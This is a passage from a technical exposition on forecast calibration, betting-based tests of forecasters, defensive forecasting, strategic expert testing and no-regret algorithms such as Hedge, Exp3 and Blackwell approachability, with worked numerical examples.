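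Foster and Vohra call the rules that mark certain days "checking rules". The proof of the profit identity works for any set of days, so the identity also holds when only the marked days are counted. The most that a price-based bettor could have made on those days is therefore the calibration error over the same days.

Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra (2003), in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, proved that a single forecasting scheme can be calibrated on the days marked by each rule in a countable collection, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The theorem covers all the rules that computer programs can carry out, because every program is a finite text and finite texts can be numbered this way.

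The guarantee for countably many rules doesn't extend to all possible rules, of which there are uncountably many. Foster and Vohra explain the difference in terms of time. With countably many rules, a forecaster looking back from some distant date will find that the forecasts agree with the past. Passing every rule would imply merging, a stronger property that guarantees agreement with future outcomes, and a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather cannot achieve that.

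The theorem holds only in the limit. For a finite number of rounds, Foster and colleagues bound the error in terms of the complexity of the family of checking rules, so the guarantee is generally weaker for a richer family.

### Skeptic's capital

So far the bettors have traded at most one share per round. Skeptic starts with a capital of 1 and may reinvest winnings, but must never risk debt. Otherwise, Skeptic could profit even from perfect forecasts. Suppose the price is 50% and a fair coin decides the weather. A bettor with unlimited credit can buy two shares, then four, then eight, until it rains. The first rainy day makes up for all earlier losses and leaves a profit of 1, but this profit isn't evidence about the quality of the forecasts.

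With the ban, a large capital is evidence against the forecasts. If the forecasts are the true probabilities, the chance that Skeptic's capital ever grows from 1 to C is at most 1/C. Vovk and colleagues also cite a converse by the mathematician Jean Ville. If a forecaster's probabilities come from a distribution that gives some event a chance of less than 1 in 1,000, Skeptic has a strategy that turns 1 into more than 1,000 whenever that event happens. Any statistical test that rejects a distribution when an improbable event occurs therefore has an equivalent betting strategy.

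In the earlier example, the forecast was 30% on 1,000 days and it rained on 420 of them. If Skeptic starts with a capital of 1 and each day buys a number of shares equal to a tenth of the current capital, the capital grows by 7% on a rainy day and shrinks by 3% on a dry one. It ends at $1.07^{420} \times 0.97^{580}$, or about 47,000, regardless of the order of the days, whereas buying one share a day earned 120.

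"No profit" can therefore mean either that a flat-stakes bettor's profit is sublinear in T or that Skeptic's capital stays bounded. Bounded capital is the stricter requirement if Skeptic can use the flat bettor's rules and reinvest the winnings.

To prove this, let $g_t$ be the flat bettor's gain in round t, and let G be the total over n rounds. Skeptic copies the bettor but multiplies each stake by ε times the current capital, where ε is at most 1/2. After n rounds, the capital is the product of the factors $1+\varepsilon g_t$. If it never exceeds C, the logarithms of these factors add up to at most ln C. Since ln(1 + x) is at least x − x² when x is between −1/2 and 1/2, and no gain is larger than 1 in size, it follows that

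$$\varepsilon G-\varepsilon^2 n\le \ln C,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{G}{n}\le\frac{\ln C}{\varepsilon n}+\varepsilon.$$

With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the flat bettor's profit averages at most 0.0107 per round over a million rounds. The first term of the bound goes to zero as n grows, and Skeptic can remove the second by splitting the starting capital among smaller and smaller values of ε.

A calibrated forecaster can still be exploited by a bettor who reinvests winnings. For example, a forecaster might get every day exactly right except those numbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when the forecast is 50% and it always rains. After 10,000 days, a bettor who stakes the same amount each time has gained 0.50 on each of 100 days, or 50 in total. Over T days this profit grows only as √T, so the average profit per day tends to zero and the forecaster is calibrated. But a Skeptic who bets all their capital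 on rain on each of those 100 days doubles it 100 times.

Skeptic can also detect patterns that checking rules miss. Ville showed in 1939 that, for any countable collection of checking rules, there is a sequence of heads and tails in which the long-run frequency of heads is one half under every rule, but heads never fall behind tails in the running count. With a fair coin, the lead would keep changing. Skeptic has a betting strategy that makes him infinitely rich on Ville's sequence.

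*Probability and Finance* (Shafer and Vovk, 2001) uses this idea to define "almost surely" without assuming any probabilities. An event happens almost surely if Skeptic has a strategy that never risks bankruptcy and makes Skeptic infinitely rich if the event doesn't happen. Such betting tests also apply to Bayesian forecasts. According to *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023), coherence is too weak a test of these forecasts, because ruling out Dutch books across time doesn't restrict how forecasts made at different times relate to each other.

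### Choosing the price that defeats the bettor

Vovk and colleagues found a very simple way for Forecaster to stop Skeptic from gaining anything. In their version of the game, Skeptic first announces a function S(p), the number of shares to buy at each possible price. Forecaster then states p, Nature sees p and decides the weather, and Skeptic's capital changes by S(p)(y − p). If S is continuous, Forecaster can always choose p so that this change is zero or negative. There are three cases:

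- If S(p) is zero at some price, Forecaster states that price, and Skeptic makes no bet.
- If S(p) is positive at every price, Forecaster states 1. Skeptic then pays 1 for shares that can never pay more than 1.
- If S(p) is negative at every price, Forecaster states 0. Skeptic then sells shares for nothing, and has to pay 1 on each if it rains.

These three cases cover every possibility, because a continuous function that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero somewhere in between. Skeptic's capital therefore never rises above 1, and Forecaster doesn't need to randomise or keep the forecast secret. Vovk and colleagues call this defensive forecasting.

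Forecaster's strategy can fail if Skeptic's bet S does not vary continuously with the forecast. Suppose it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. A Skeptic who buys one share when the forecast is below 50% and sells one otherwise gains at least 0.50 every day. This S jumps from +1 to −1 without passing through zero, so none of the three cases applies. If S instead falls steadily from +1 at 49% to −1 at 51%, Forecaster states 50% and Skeptic does not bet. Vovk and colleagues show that, when Nature follows this rule, defensive forecasts designed for sufficiently narrow continuous tests approach 50%. These forecasts are still miscalibrated in the strict sense, but detecting this would require measuring them with unlimited precision.

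Forecaster can defend against several strategies at once by treating them as one Skeptic with several accounts. Suppose there are ten continuous strategies, each with a starting capital of 0.1. Their combined stake is also continuous, so Forecaster can keep the total capital at or below 1. No account can go into debt, so none can exceed 1, which is ten times its starting amount. The same argument works for an infinite list of strategies if their starting capitals add up to 1 and the combined stake is still continuous.

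Forecaster can turn a theorem of probability into a forecasting method by defending against a betting strategy that proves it. For example, one proof of the law of large numbers gives Skeptic a strategy that makes him rich whenever the difference between the average forecast and the frequency of rain does not converge to zero. If Forecaster defends against that strategy, the difference must converge to zero on every sequence. Vovk and colleagues conjecture that every natural result of classical probability theory has a continuous strategy of this kind.

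However, the less demanding Skeptic's strategy is, the less sensible the forecasts are. If Skeptic always buys, Forecaster states a 100% chance of rain every day. This guarantees that it never rains more often than forecast, but the forecasts are useless for predicting the weather.

Tests that depend discontinuously on the forecast require randomisation. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, used von Neumann's minimax theorem to show that randomised forecasts can pass any given set of statistical tests. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) derives such results from the continuous case. A small random shift in the forecast smooths out the jumps in Skeptic's function. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, proved that this result requires Forecaster to be able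 to compute the forecasts with ever greater precision. This fits with the earlier observation that on a fixed grid, Nature can force a small error in every round, and Skeptic can grow rich by betting on these errors.

### Correcting errors at similar prices

Later versions of defensive forecasting drop Skeptic's capital and use only the past errors. To choose today's forecast, Forecaster computes, for each possible p,

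$$S(p)=\sum_{s<t}k(p,p_s)\,(y_s-p_s),$$

where the kernel k(p, q) measures how similar two forecasts are. S(p) is positive if it has rained more often than forecast on days with forecasts near p, and negative if it has rained less often. Forecaster then applies the same three cases. Suppose there has been too much rain at forecasts near 30% and too little at forecasts near 50%. There is then a price in between at which the two effects cancel, and Forecaster can state that price. Foster's algorithm would instead draw at random between two neighbouring values.

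Vovk and colleagues call the method K29, after Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of the weak law of large numbers. They compared it with Laplace's rule, which forecasts roughly the event's frequency so far. On 1,000 simulated coin tosses, the two methods' forecasts were almost indistinguishable. They then added 1,000 zeros, followed by 1,000 ones. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly during the zeros, whereas Laplace's rule still gave about 25% at their end. During the ones, K29's forecasts rose again but slowed around 50%.

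The kernel version has a short proof that gives an explicit bound. Suppose we can write the kernel as an inner product k(p, q) = Φ(p)·Φ(q), where Φ(p) is a list of features of the price, possibly an infinite one. Consider bettors whose stake is a weighted sum of these features, f(p) = w·Φ(p). Let V be the sum of the vectors $(y_t-p_t)\Phi(p_t)$ over all rounds so far. A bettor's total profit is w·V, so a short V means a small profit for every such bettor. When a round with forecast p and outcome y is added, the squared length of V changes by

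$$2(y-p)S(p)+(y-p)^2k(p,p).$$

Forecaster chose p to make the first term zero or negative. If k(p, p) is never larger than M², the second term is at most M², so the length of V after T rounds is at most M√T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the profit satisfies

$$\left|\sum_{t=1}^{T}f(p_t)(y_t-p_t)\right|\le \lVert w\rVert\, M\sqrt{T}.$$

The analysis of Foster's algorithm also tracked a sum of squares, but the middle term there was zero only on average. Here the middle term is never positive, so the bound holds on every sequence.

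Vovk's *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* halves the bound by adding ½(1 − 2p)k(p, p) to S(p). Since y is 0 or 1, (y − p)² equals p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(y − p). With the correction, the choice of p also handles the term with the factor y − p. The remaining term, p(1 − p)k(p, p), is at most M²/4.

The size of w depends on how sharply the bettor's stake changes with the price. Vovk uses a kernel with a simple formula,

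$$k(p,q)=\tfrac12\min(p,q)^2+\tfrac12\min(1-p,1-q)^2+\tfrac56,$$

for which M² = 4/3. The squared size of a betting rule is then the square of its average stake plus the average of its squared slope, taken over all prices from 0 to 1. For a million rounds, this gives the following limits on profit.

| Betting rule | Size | Limit with K29 | Limit with Vovk's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys one share at every price | 1 | 1,155 | 577 |
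| Stake between −1 and 1, slope at most 1 | at most 1.41 | 1,633 | 816 |
| Buys one share at 30%, falling to none at 29% and 31% | 14.1 | 16,330 | 8,165 |
| Buys one share at 30%, falling to none at 29.9% and 30.1% | 44.7 | 51,640 | 25,820 |

The guarantee weakens as the rule gets steeper, and a rule with a jump has infinite size. All the limits still grow only as √T.

The kernel can also compare days by other information, such as air pressure. Forecaster then corrects for past errors on days when both the forecast and the air pressure were similar, which protects against bettors who use both. Vovk calls this property calibration-cum-resolution. It addresses the weakness of forecasting 50% every day while rain and sun alternate, as long as the information includes whether the day is odd or even. Perdomo and Recht point out that Forecaster can combine guarantees by adding the corresponding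 kernels.

Forecaster can easily find where S(p) is zero by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the zero. Ten halvings locate it to within 0.001. But with a general kernel, each evaluation of S uses every earlier round, so forecasts take longer to compute as the game goes on.

### Smooth calibration

The second row of the table leads to a weaker form of calibration, measured by the smooth calibration error. This is the largest profit that any bettor could have made by setting the stake as a function of the price, with stakes between −1 and 1 that differ by no more than the prices do. Definitions vary slightly in the literature. With the kernel above, K29 keeps the smooth calibration error to at most √(8T/3), or about 1.63√T. Ji and Gu's lower bound shows that no method can achieve an error of lower order than √T.

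Foster and Hart illustrate the difference from ordinary calibration with an example. On 200 days the forecast was 30.01% and it rained 10 times, and on 100 days the forecast was 29.99% and it rained 80 times. Someone who used the forecasts as prices, selling bets on rain at the higher one and buying them at the lower one, would have made about 100. But a smooth bettor's stakes at these two prices can differ by at most 0.0002, so the gains and losses nearly cancel and the profit is at most about 0.02. It rained on 90 of the 300 days, or 30%, so the forecasts were accurate enough for most purposes.

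Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced a closely related notion, weak calibration, in 2004, and showed that deterministic forecasts can achieve it. Foster and Hart later proved that weak and smooth calibration are essentially equivalent. They also showed that smooth calibration can be achieved even when forecasts are "leaky", meaning that Nature sees each forecast before choosing the weather. The kernel proof still works in this case because the chosen p makes (y − p)S(p) zero or negative for both possible outcomes, so y can depend on p.

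Foster and Hart's procedure uses only a fixed number of recent rounds, and its forecasts lie on a finite grid. It needs no randomisation, but its forecasts can be harder to compute than those for ordinary calibration. If outcomes respond continuously to the published forecast, a smoothly calibrated forecaster must usually publish forecasts that approximately come true. These are approximate fixed points of the response, and they are generally hard to compute when there are many possible outcomes. When there are only two, such as rain or no rain, repeatedly halving the range of possible forecasts is enough to find one.

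Adding a small amount of randomness to smoothly calibrated forecasts makes them calibrated in the ordinary sense, up to an error that depends on the spacing of a grid. Perdomo and Recht describe a simplified version of Kakade and Foster's procedure, which randomly rounds each defensive forecast to one of the two nearest grid points. On a grid with steps of 5%, a forecast of 89% becomes 90% with probability 0.8 and 85% with probability 0.2, so the average is still 89%. The probability of rounding to 90% rises steadily from zero for a forecast of 85% to one at 90%, then falls steadily to zero at 95%. This probability is a continuous function of the original forecast, so the kernel bound applies to it. Nature may see the original forecast but not how it will be rounded.

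### What passing a test shows

A defensive forecaster can make forecasts that pass the tests of every bettor in a large class. Perdomo and Recht describe this as indistinguishability, because those tests do not distinguish the outcomes from random draws with the stated probabilities. This holds even if the outcomes were not drawn that way and the forecaster knows nothing about the weather.

They give an extreme example. Suppose a forecaster has to state a temperature each day so that the actual temperature stays below it on 90% of days. The forecaster can state an impossibly high temperature on nine days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the tenth. This passes the test perfectly without using any information about the day's weather.

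Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a very broad family of tests cannot reliably expose such forecasters. Foster and Vohra, who survey the results, consider tests that reach a verdict after a fixed number of rounds and give anyone who states the true probabilities at least a 1 − ε chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni's theorem is that for every such test, some randomised method has at least a 1 − ε chance of passing on every sequence of outcomes.

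A one-day test illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the test may fail a truthful forecaster with probability at most ε = 5%. It can then fail a forecaster on a rainy day only if the forecast chance of rain was 5% or less, and on a dry day only if it was 95% or more, so anyone who says 50% is certain to pass.

For longer tests, Sandroni used a minimax argument like Hart's proof for calibration. Nature chooses a probability distribution over weather sequences, possibly at random, and Forecaster wins by passing the test. A random choice among distributions is itself a distribution, so if Forecaster knew how Nature was choosing, it could state the true conditional probabilities and pass with probability at least 1 − ε. By the minimax theorem, there is then a single randomised plan that passes with at least that probability whatever distribution Nature chooses.

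Keeping the test secret doesn't help if the forecaster knows which tests are possible, because a random choice among good tests is also a good test. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls the field "strategic hypothesis testing", since the people being tested know the test and adapt to it.

Scoring rules cannot solve the problem on their own either. Under the logarithmic score, for example, the best long-run average is the entropy of the weather, a measure of how unpredictable it is. A tester would have to know this entropy in advance to decide whether a forecaster's score was good enough. A scoring rule can still show which of two forecasters did better. Foster and Vohra mention a similar difficulty with fund managers, who can use derivatives to produce good returns for long periods while concealing the risk of a large loss.

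### Tests that ignorant forecasters cannot pass

Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg avoided Sandroni's theorem by dropping one of its conditions, the time limit. In their 2006 test, the forecaster submits a complete forecasting method, which determines a distribution over infinite weather sequences. The test assigns to each distribution a set of sequences that has probability one under that distribution but is very small in a topological sense. For example, if a fair coin determines whether it rains each day, the sequences in which the frequency of rain tends to one half form such a set. The forecaster passes if the actual weather sequence belongs to the set. A truthful forecaster passes with probability one, but only a topologically small collection of distributions gives the set positive probability.

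Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed that a randomised forecaster can still pass this test without knowing anything. Dekel and Feinberg also have a modified version that resists such forecasters, but the proof that it exists assumes the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of set theory do not settle. Olszewski and Sandroni found another resistant test that relies on the axiom of choice instead.

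They also proposed a more practical compromise, a test that must fail a bad forecaster after finitely many rounds but may take forever to pass a good one. Some tests of this kind cannot be passed without knowledge, although an ignorant forecaster can take an extremely long time to fail.

These tests use what the forecaster would have predicted had the weather been different. Two forecasters may have identical records even if they would have made different forecasts after rain on a day that stayed dry. Most practical tests use only the record. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that ignorant forecasters can pass again if the test must ignore these hypothetical forecasts and any failure must come in finite time. Eran Shmaya extended this result to tests that may take infinitely long to fail a forecaster. Whether any exceptions exist depends on whether one accepts the axiom of choice or the axiom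 of determinacy, which are incompatible axioms of set theory.

Another approach is to make assumptions about Nature. Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Weinstein assume that the weather's distribution can be learned from data, and that new data eventually have little effect on predictions about the distant future. In their test, the forecaster must name a date by which she will have learned enough to make sharp predictions of future frequencies. An informed forecaster passes and an uninformed one cannot, but the test may reject the truth if the weather doesn't satisfy the assumptions.

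Comparing forecasters can also help. Feinberg and Colin Stewart's cross-calibration test groups days by what every forecaster predicted. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and another gives 60% on the same 1,000 days. Each could be calibrated over a longer record, but at least one is wrong on these days, because it can't have rained on both 30% and 60% of them. The comparison is most useful when one forecaster knows the true probabilities. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that in tests meant to pick out such a forecaster, if no forecaster knows the true probabilities, each can pass independently, whatever the weather does.

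All of these results allow the ignorant forecaster unlimited computing power. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra showed in 2009 that limiting this power changes the conclusion. In their test, the sequence of outcomes may encode a number followed by its factors. For example, a sequence of rainy and sunny days might spell out 8,051 in binary, then 83 and 97. A forecaster fails the test if a correct factorisation appears and they had not given it a high probability.

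A truthful forecaster is still very likely to pass. If the weather is designed to spell out correct factors, the true probabilities reflect this, and if it is a series of coin tosses, the factors of a long number will almost never appear by chance. But an ignorant forecaster has to be ready for weather that spells out the factors, so it must be able to find them. The test only has to multiply the factors together, which takes time proportional to the length of the record. Finding the factors of large numbers is much harder, as far as anyone knows, and many commercial encryption systems depend on that difficulty.

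Sandroni's ignorant forecaster may therefore need far more computing power than the test. Foster and Vohra suggest judging a successful record partly by how complex the forecaster is compared with the test. They argue that we should be sceptical of the forecasts if a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

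## Regret against fixed strategies

People usually want forecasts to help them decide something, such as whether to take an umbrella. They can act on calibrated forecasts, but Foster and colleagues point out that calibration is very demanding, because the forecaster has to get details right that make no difference to the decision. The best proven bound on the calibration error over $T$ rounds is of order $T^{0.663}$, whereas a player who works on the decisions directly can keep regret to order $\sqrt{T}$.

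In each round of the decision game, the player follows one of N fixed strategies, usually chosen at random, and each strategy suffers a loss between 0 and 1. As before, Nature may know the probabilities but not the result of the draw. The external regret after T rounds is

$$\hat L-\min_i L_i,$$

where $\hat L$ is the player's total loss and $L_i$ is the total loss of strategy i. With rewards instead of losses, it is the best strategy's reward minus the player's.

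Suppose the loss is 1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day or getting wet without one, and 0 otherwise. The ten days of weather from the earlier example repeat for 1,000 days. Someone who always takes an umbrella is wrong on 500 days, and so is someone who never does. Someone who takes one only if it rained the day before is wrong on 400. A player who is wrong on 430 days has a regret of 30 relative to the best of these three strategies.

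A player is Hannan consistent if the regret per round goes to zero or below with probability one, whatever Nature does. The term is named after the statistician James Hannan, who gave the first such method in 1956. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) defines regret in a game with several players as what one player lost by not playing a single action throughout, assuming the other players' choices would have stayed the same. Policy regret, unlike external regret, accounts for how an opponent might have reacted to that action.

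### Following the leader

The problem is easy if one strategy never errs. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, describe a player who follows the majority of the strategies that have been right every time so far. Whenever the player makes a mistake, at least half of those strategies were wrong too, and the player drops them. With 1,000 strategies at the start, the player can make at most nine mistakes, because a tenth would leave less than one strategy.

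When every strategy errs sometimes, a player can fail badly by following the leader, the obvious method of choosing the strategy with the smallest total loss so far. In an example with two strategies, A loses 0.5 on the first day and B loses nothing. After that, B loses 1 on each even day and A loses 1 on each odd day. On day 2 the player follows B, which has the lower total, and loses 1. A now has the lower total, so the player follows A on day 3 and loses 1 again. After 1,000 days of this, the player has lost at least 999, while A has lost 499.5 and B has lost 500. The regret after T days is about T/2.

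Any other deterministic method has the same weakness, because Nature can predict each choice and give it a loss of 1 while giving every other strategy a loss of 0. After T rounds the player has lost T. The losses of the N strategies also add up to T, so the best of them has lost at most T/N.

### Multiplicative weights

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire's algorithm Hedge avoids both problems by changing its choices gradually and at random. It builds on earlier methods by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth and by Vovk, and works as follows:

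1. Every strategy starts with a weight of 1.
2. In each round, the player follows a strategy drawn at random, with probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. After the round, the player multiplies the weight of each strategy by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where ℓ is its loss in that round.

The learning rate η determines how strongly the player reacts to a loss. The table shows the first four days of the umbrella example with η = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so a loss of 1 halves a strategy's weight. The day before these four was dry. The three numbers in each group are for "always", "never" and "same as yesterday", in that order.

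| Day | Weather | Weights | Chances | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | rain | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | rain | 1, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.57, 0.14, 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 4 | dry | 1, 0.125, 0.5 | 0.62, 0.08, 0.31 | 0.92 |

The player's expected loss over the four days is 1.98, and the best strategy, "always", loses 1. A learning rate this high would be a bad choice for a long game, because the player would more or less be following the leader.

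We can bound the regret by tracking the total weight W. Let $p_i$ be the chance of following strategy i in some round, $\ell_i$ its loss, and $\bar\ell$ the player's expected loss. The round multiplies W by the average of $e^{-\eta\ell_i}$, and a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding limits this factor:

$$\sum_i p_i e^{-\eta \ell_i}\le e^{-\eta\bar\ell+\eta^2/8}.$$

This holds because the logarithm of the left side, as a function of η, has value 0 and slope $-\bar\ell$ at η = 0. Its second derivative is always the variance of some random number between 0 and 1, which is at most 1/4.

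The total weight starts at N. From now on let $\hat L$ be the player's total expected loss. After T rounds, W is at most $N e^{-\eta\hat L+\eta^2T/8}$. It is also at least the weight of the best strategy alone, which is $e^{-\eta L^*}$ if that strategy's total loss is $L^*$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\hat L-L^*\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A low learning rate makes the first term large, because the player takes a long time to find the best strategy. A high one makes the second term large, because the player overreacts. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N/T), and the bound is then

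$$\hat L-L^*\le\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

For ten strategies and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 107, or 0.011 per round. The best learning rate is then 0.043, so a loss of 1 reduces a strategy's weight by about 4%. In the umbrella example with 1,000 days and three strategies, the player is wrong on at most 423 days on average, compared with 400 for the best strategy.

The proof holds however the losses are chosen, so an adaptive Nature may base them on everything up to the previous round. The actual loss also depends on the player's random draws. Over 10,000 rounds, it exceeds the expected loss by more than 152 with probability at most 1%. A player who doesn't know the number of rounds T can guess it, and restart with double the guess whenever the game goes on longer. This multiplies the bound by at most 3.4.

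But gradual change alone is not enough. *Hindsight Rational Learning for Sequential Decision-Making* (Morrill, 2022) compares Hedge with softmax policy gradient, a common reinforcement learning method, in matching pennies, a game in which one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails afterwards. Hedge succeeds and policy gradient fails. Hedge adjusts its weights according to the losses alone, whereas policy gradient adjusts an action's score in proportion to the chance of playing it, so an action that has become rare recovers very slowly.

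### What the logarithm means

Hedge's bound is essentially the best possible. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) proved in *How to Use Expert Advice* that for large N and T, the smallest regret any method can guarantee is √(T ln N/2), which has the same constant as Hedge's bound.

Their lower bound uses strategies that guess at random. Suppose a fair coin decides the weather each day and each of N strategies predicts it by tossing its own coin. Over T days, the player makes T/2 mistakes on average, whatever method they use. Each strategy also averages T/2 mistakes, with a standard deviation of √T/2. The luckiest of N such strategies typically beats the average by about √(2 ln N) standard deviations, or √(T ln N/2) mistakes. For small N, its lead is smaller than this formula gives. With ten strategies and 10,000 days, the lead averages about 77, compared with the bound of 107.

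Regret can be much smaller if some strategy is very good. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also give an algorithm for predicting a yes-or-no outcome whose regret is at most √(L ln N) + ½ log₂ N if the player knows the best strategy loses no more than L. With ten strategies and L = 100, this bound is about 17, however long the game lasts.

The number of strategies appears in the bound only inside a logarithm, so a very large class adds little to the regret. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound rises from 107 for ten strategies to 263 for a million and 1,073 for $10^{100}$. But Hedge has to update a weight for every strategy in every round, and no computer could store $10^{100}$ weights. The difficulty with large classes is mostly computational, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi devote a chapter to algorithms that handle them efficiently.

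One useful large class is the set of strategies that play one action for a while and then switch to another. With ten actions, 10,000 rounds and at most five switches, this class has about 5 × $10^{23}$ members, and Hedge's regret bound is about 520. Auer and colleagues show how to compete with such a class without listing its members. After each round, the player gives every action a small share of the total weight, so an action that has done badly for a long time can recover quickly when it starts to do well.

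As with betting rules, the class of all possible lists of choices is too large for Hedge's bound to be useful. With two actions, the bound on regret is 0.59T, while tossing a coin every day gives expected regret of at most T/2.

### Seeing only one reward

Hedge requires the player to find out how every strategy did. In what Auer and colleagues call the adversarial bandit problem, the player finds out only how the chosen strategy did. Their example is a sender who chooses a route for data packets through a network and learns how well that route performed, but not how well the others would have. The problem is named after a gambler who chooses among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".

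Their algorithm Exp3 estimates the missing rewards. If the player chose an action with probability p and received a reward x, the estimate for that action is x/p, and the estimate for every other action is zero. Dividing by p makes up for the rounds in which the player doesn't see the action's reward. Suppose an action would pay 0.6 and the player chooses it with probability 0.2. The estimate is 3 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8, so its average is 0.6. The player then updates the weights as in Hedge, with the estimates in place of the real rewards.

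However, the estimates fluctuate a lot. If the player chooses an action 1% of the time, a single success can add 100 to that action's estimated total. An action that starts badly might also become so rare that the player never notices when it improves. Exp3 therefore chooses uniformly among all K actions with a small probability γ.

These fluctuations also determine the regret. In the analysis of Hedge, the rewards or losses are at most 1, so each round adds only a small term of order η². In the analysis of Exp3, this term is proportional to the average square of the estimates. An action with reward x contributes p · p · (x/p)² = x² to it on average, because the player follows the action with probability p and the estimate is nonzero with probability p. All K actions together can therefore contribute up to K, and KT takes the place of T in the bound. Auer and colleagues prove that with the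 right γ, the expected regret against any fixed list of rewards is at most

$$2.63\sqrt{KT\ln K}.$$

For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 1,260, or 0.13 per round, about 12 times Hedge's bound. The player chooses at random among all the actions in about 3.7% of the rounds.

The regret in a single run can be of order $T^{3/4}$, much larger than the average. A variant called Exp3.P prevents this by adding a bonus to the estimates of rarely chosen actions. A player who uses it is Hannan consistent even if they see only their own payoffs and don't know the rules of the game or how many opponents there are.

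No bandit algorithm can do much better. Auer and colleagues consider K actions with rewards of 0 or 1, where one action pays 1 slightly more often than the others, which all have equal chances. To identify the better action, the player has to try every action many times. If its advantage is of order √(K/T), the T rounds are too few to do so, and the regret is at least √(KT)/20 when T is at least K. This bound depends on K rather than its logarithm because each action needs its own trials. Auer and colleagues left open whether the extra factor √(ln K) in their upper bound was necessary, and Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck later removed it with a different algorithm.

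When many strategies choose among a few actions, the regret bound can again grow only logarithmically with the number of strategies, because trying an action provides information about every strategy that recommended it. The algorithm Exp4 uses this information to keep the expected regret against the best of N strategies to order √(KT ln N), where K is the number of actions and T the number of rounds. With ten actions, a million strategies and a million rounds, the bound is about 31,000, or 0.03 per round. If the player instead ran Exp3 and treated each strategy as a separate action, the bound would be far greater than a million, which is too large to be useful.

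### Blackwell's theorem

Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010) recount in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* that in 1956, the year of Hannan's paper, Blackwell noted that he could derive essentially the same guarantee from his own theorem on making the average of a list of payoffs approach a target set. Foster later used this theorem for calibration.

When the payoff is a single number, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a player gains nothing from knowing the opponent's randomised plan in advance. This knowledge can be decisive when the payoff is a list of numbers. Suppose the player chooses x and the opponent chooses y, both between 0 and 1. The payoff is the pair (x, y), and the player wants the two numbers to be equal. A player who knows y can copy it, but no single x works against every y. If the game is repeated, the player can copy the opponent's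 previous number, and after T rounds the averages of x and y differ by at most 1/T. The forecaster who repeated yesterday's weather relied on the same effect.

Blackwell's theorem generalises this example. The player can approach a closed convex set if and only if, for each randomised move of the opponent, a player who knew the move's probabilities could choose a reply with an expected payoff in the set.

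The method is geometric. Let a be the average payoff so far, b the nearest point of the target set, and d the distance between them. The player chooses a randomised move whose expected payoff v lies on the target's side of the plane through b at right angles to the line from b to a, whatever the opponent does. Such a move exists by the minimax theorem, because the position along that line is a single number. Working with expected payoffs, we can write the distance d′ after round t + 1 as

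$$(t+1)^2d'^2\le t^2d^2+2t\,(a-b)\cdot(v-b)+|v-b|^2.$$

The player's choice makes the middle term zero or negative. If |v − b| never exceeds M, the distance after T rounds is at most M/√T. The analysis of Foster's calibration algorithm followed the same pattern.

To obtain a no-regret method, let the list contain the player's expected loss minus the loss of each strategy. The target is the set of lists with no positive entry. A player who knew the losses in advance could always reach it by following the best strategy for that round, so the theorem applies. Under Blackwell's method, the player then follows each strategy with probability proportional to the regret towards it so far, ignoring strategies with negative regret. If no regret is positive, the player may choose any strategy. This rule, called regret matching, needs no learning rate. The sum of the squared positive regrets grows by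 at most N per round, so the regret is at most √(NT). For ten strategies and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 316, compared with 107 for Hedge.

Abernethy and colleagues proved the converse, that a player can use any no-regret algorithm to approach a target set. Their proof covers online linear optimisation, where the algorithm chooses a point in a bounded convex set and incurs a loss that is linear in that point. Hedge is an algorithm for the special case in which the point is a list of probabilities.

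In the simplest case, the target set is a cone, such as the set of lists with no positive entry. Each round, the no-regret algorithm chooses a direction pointing away from the set, and its reward is how far the payoff goes in that direction. The player sees the direction before choosing a move that keeps the expected reward at zero or below. Because the algorithm has low regret, no fixed direction would have given a much larger total reward. The distance from the average payoff to the set equals the largest average reward of any direction, so after T rounds it is at most the regret divided by T.

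For calibration, the direction is a list of stakes between −1 and 1, one for each forecast on a grid with steps of 1/m. The no-regret algorithm therefore acts as a price-based bettor, and Forecaster sees the stakes before choosing the price, as in defensive forecasting. If the stakes change from buying to selling between two neighbouring prices, Forecaster picks one of the two at random, as in Foster's algorithm, but with the probability of each price inversely proportional to the size of its stake. The bettor's expected profit is then at most 1/(2m).

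Since the bettor has low regret, no fixed rule based on prices could have earned much more than the bettor did, apart from luck in the draws. The calibration error is the most any such rule could have earned, so the forecasts are calibrated to within the grid spacing. Repeated halving again finds the right prices quickly.

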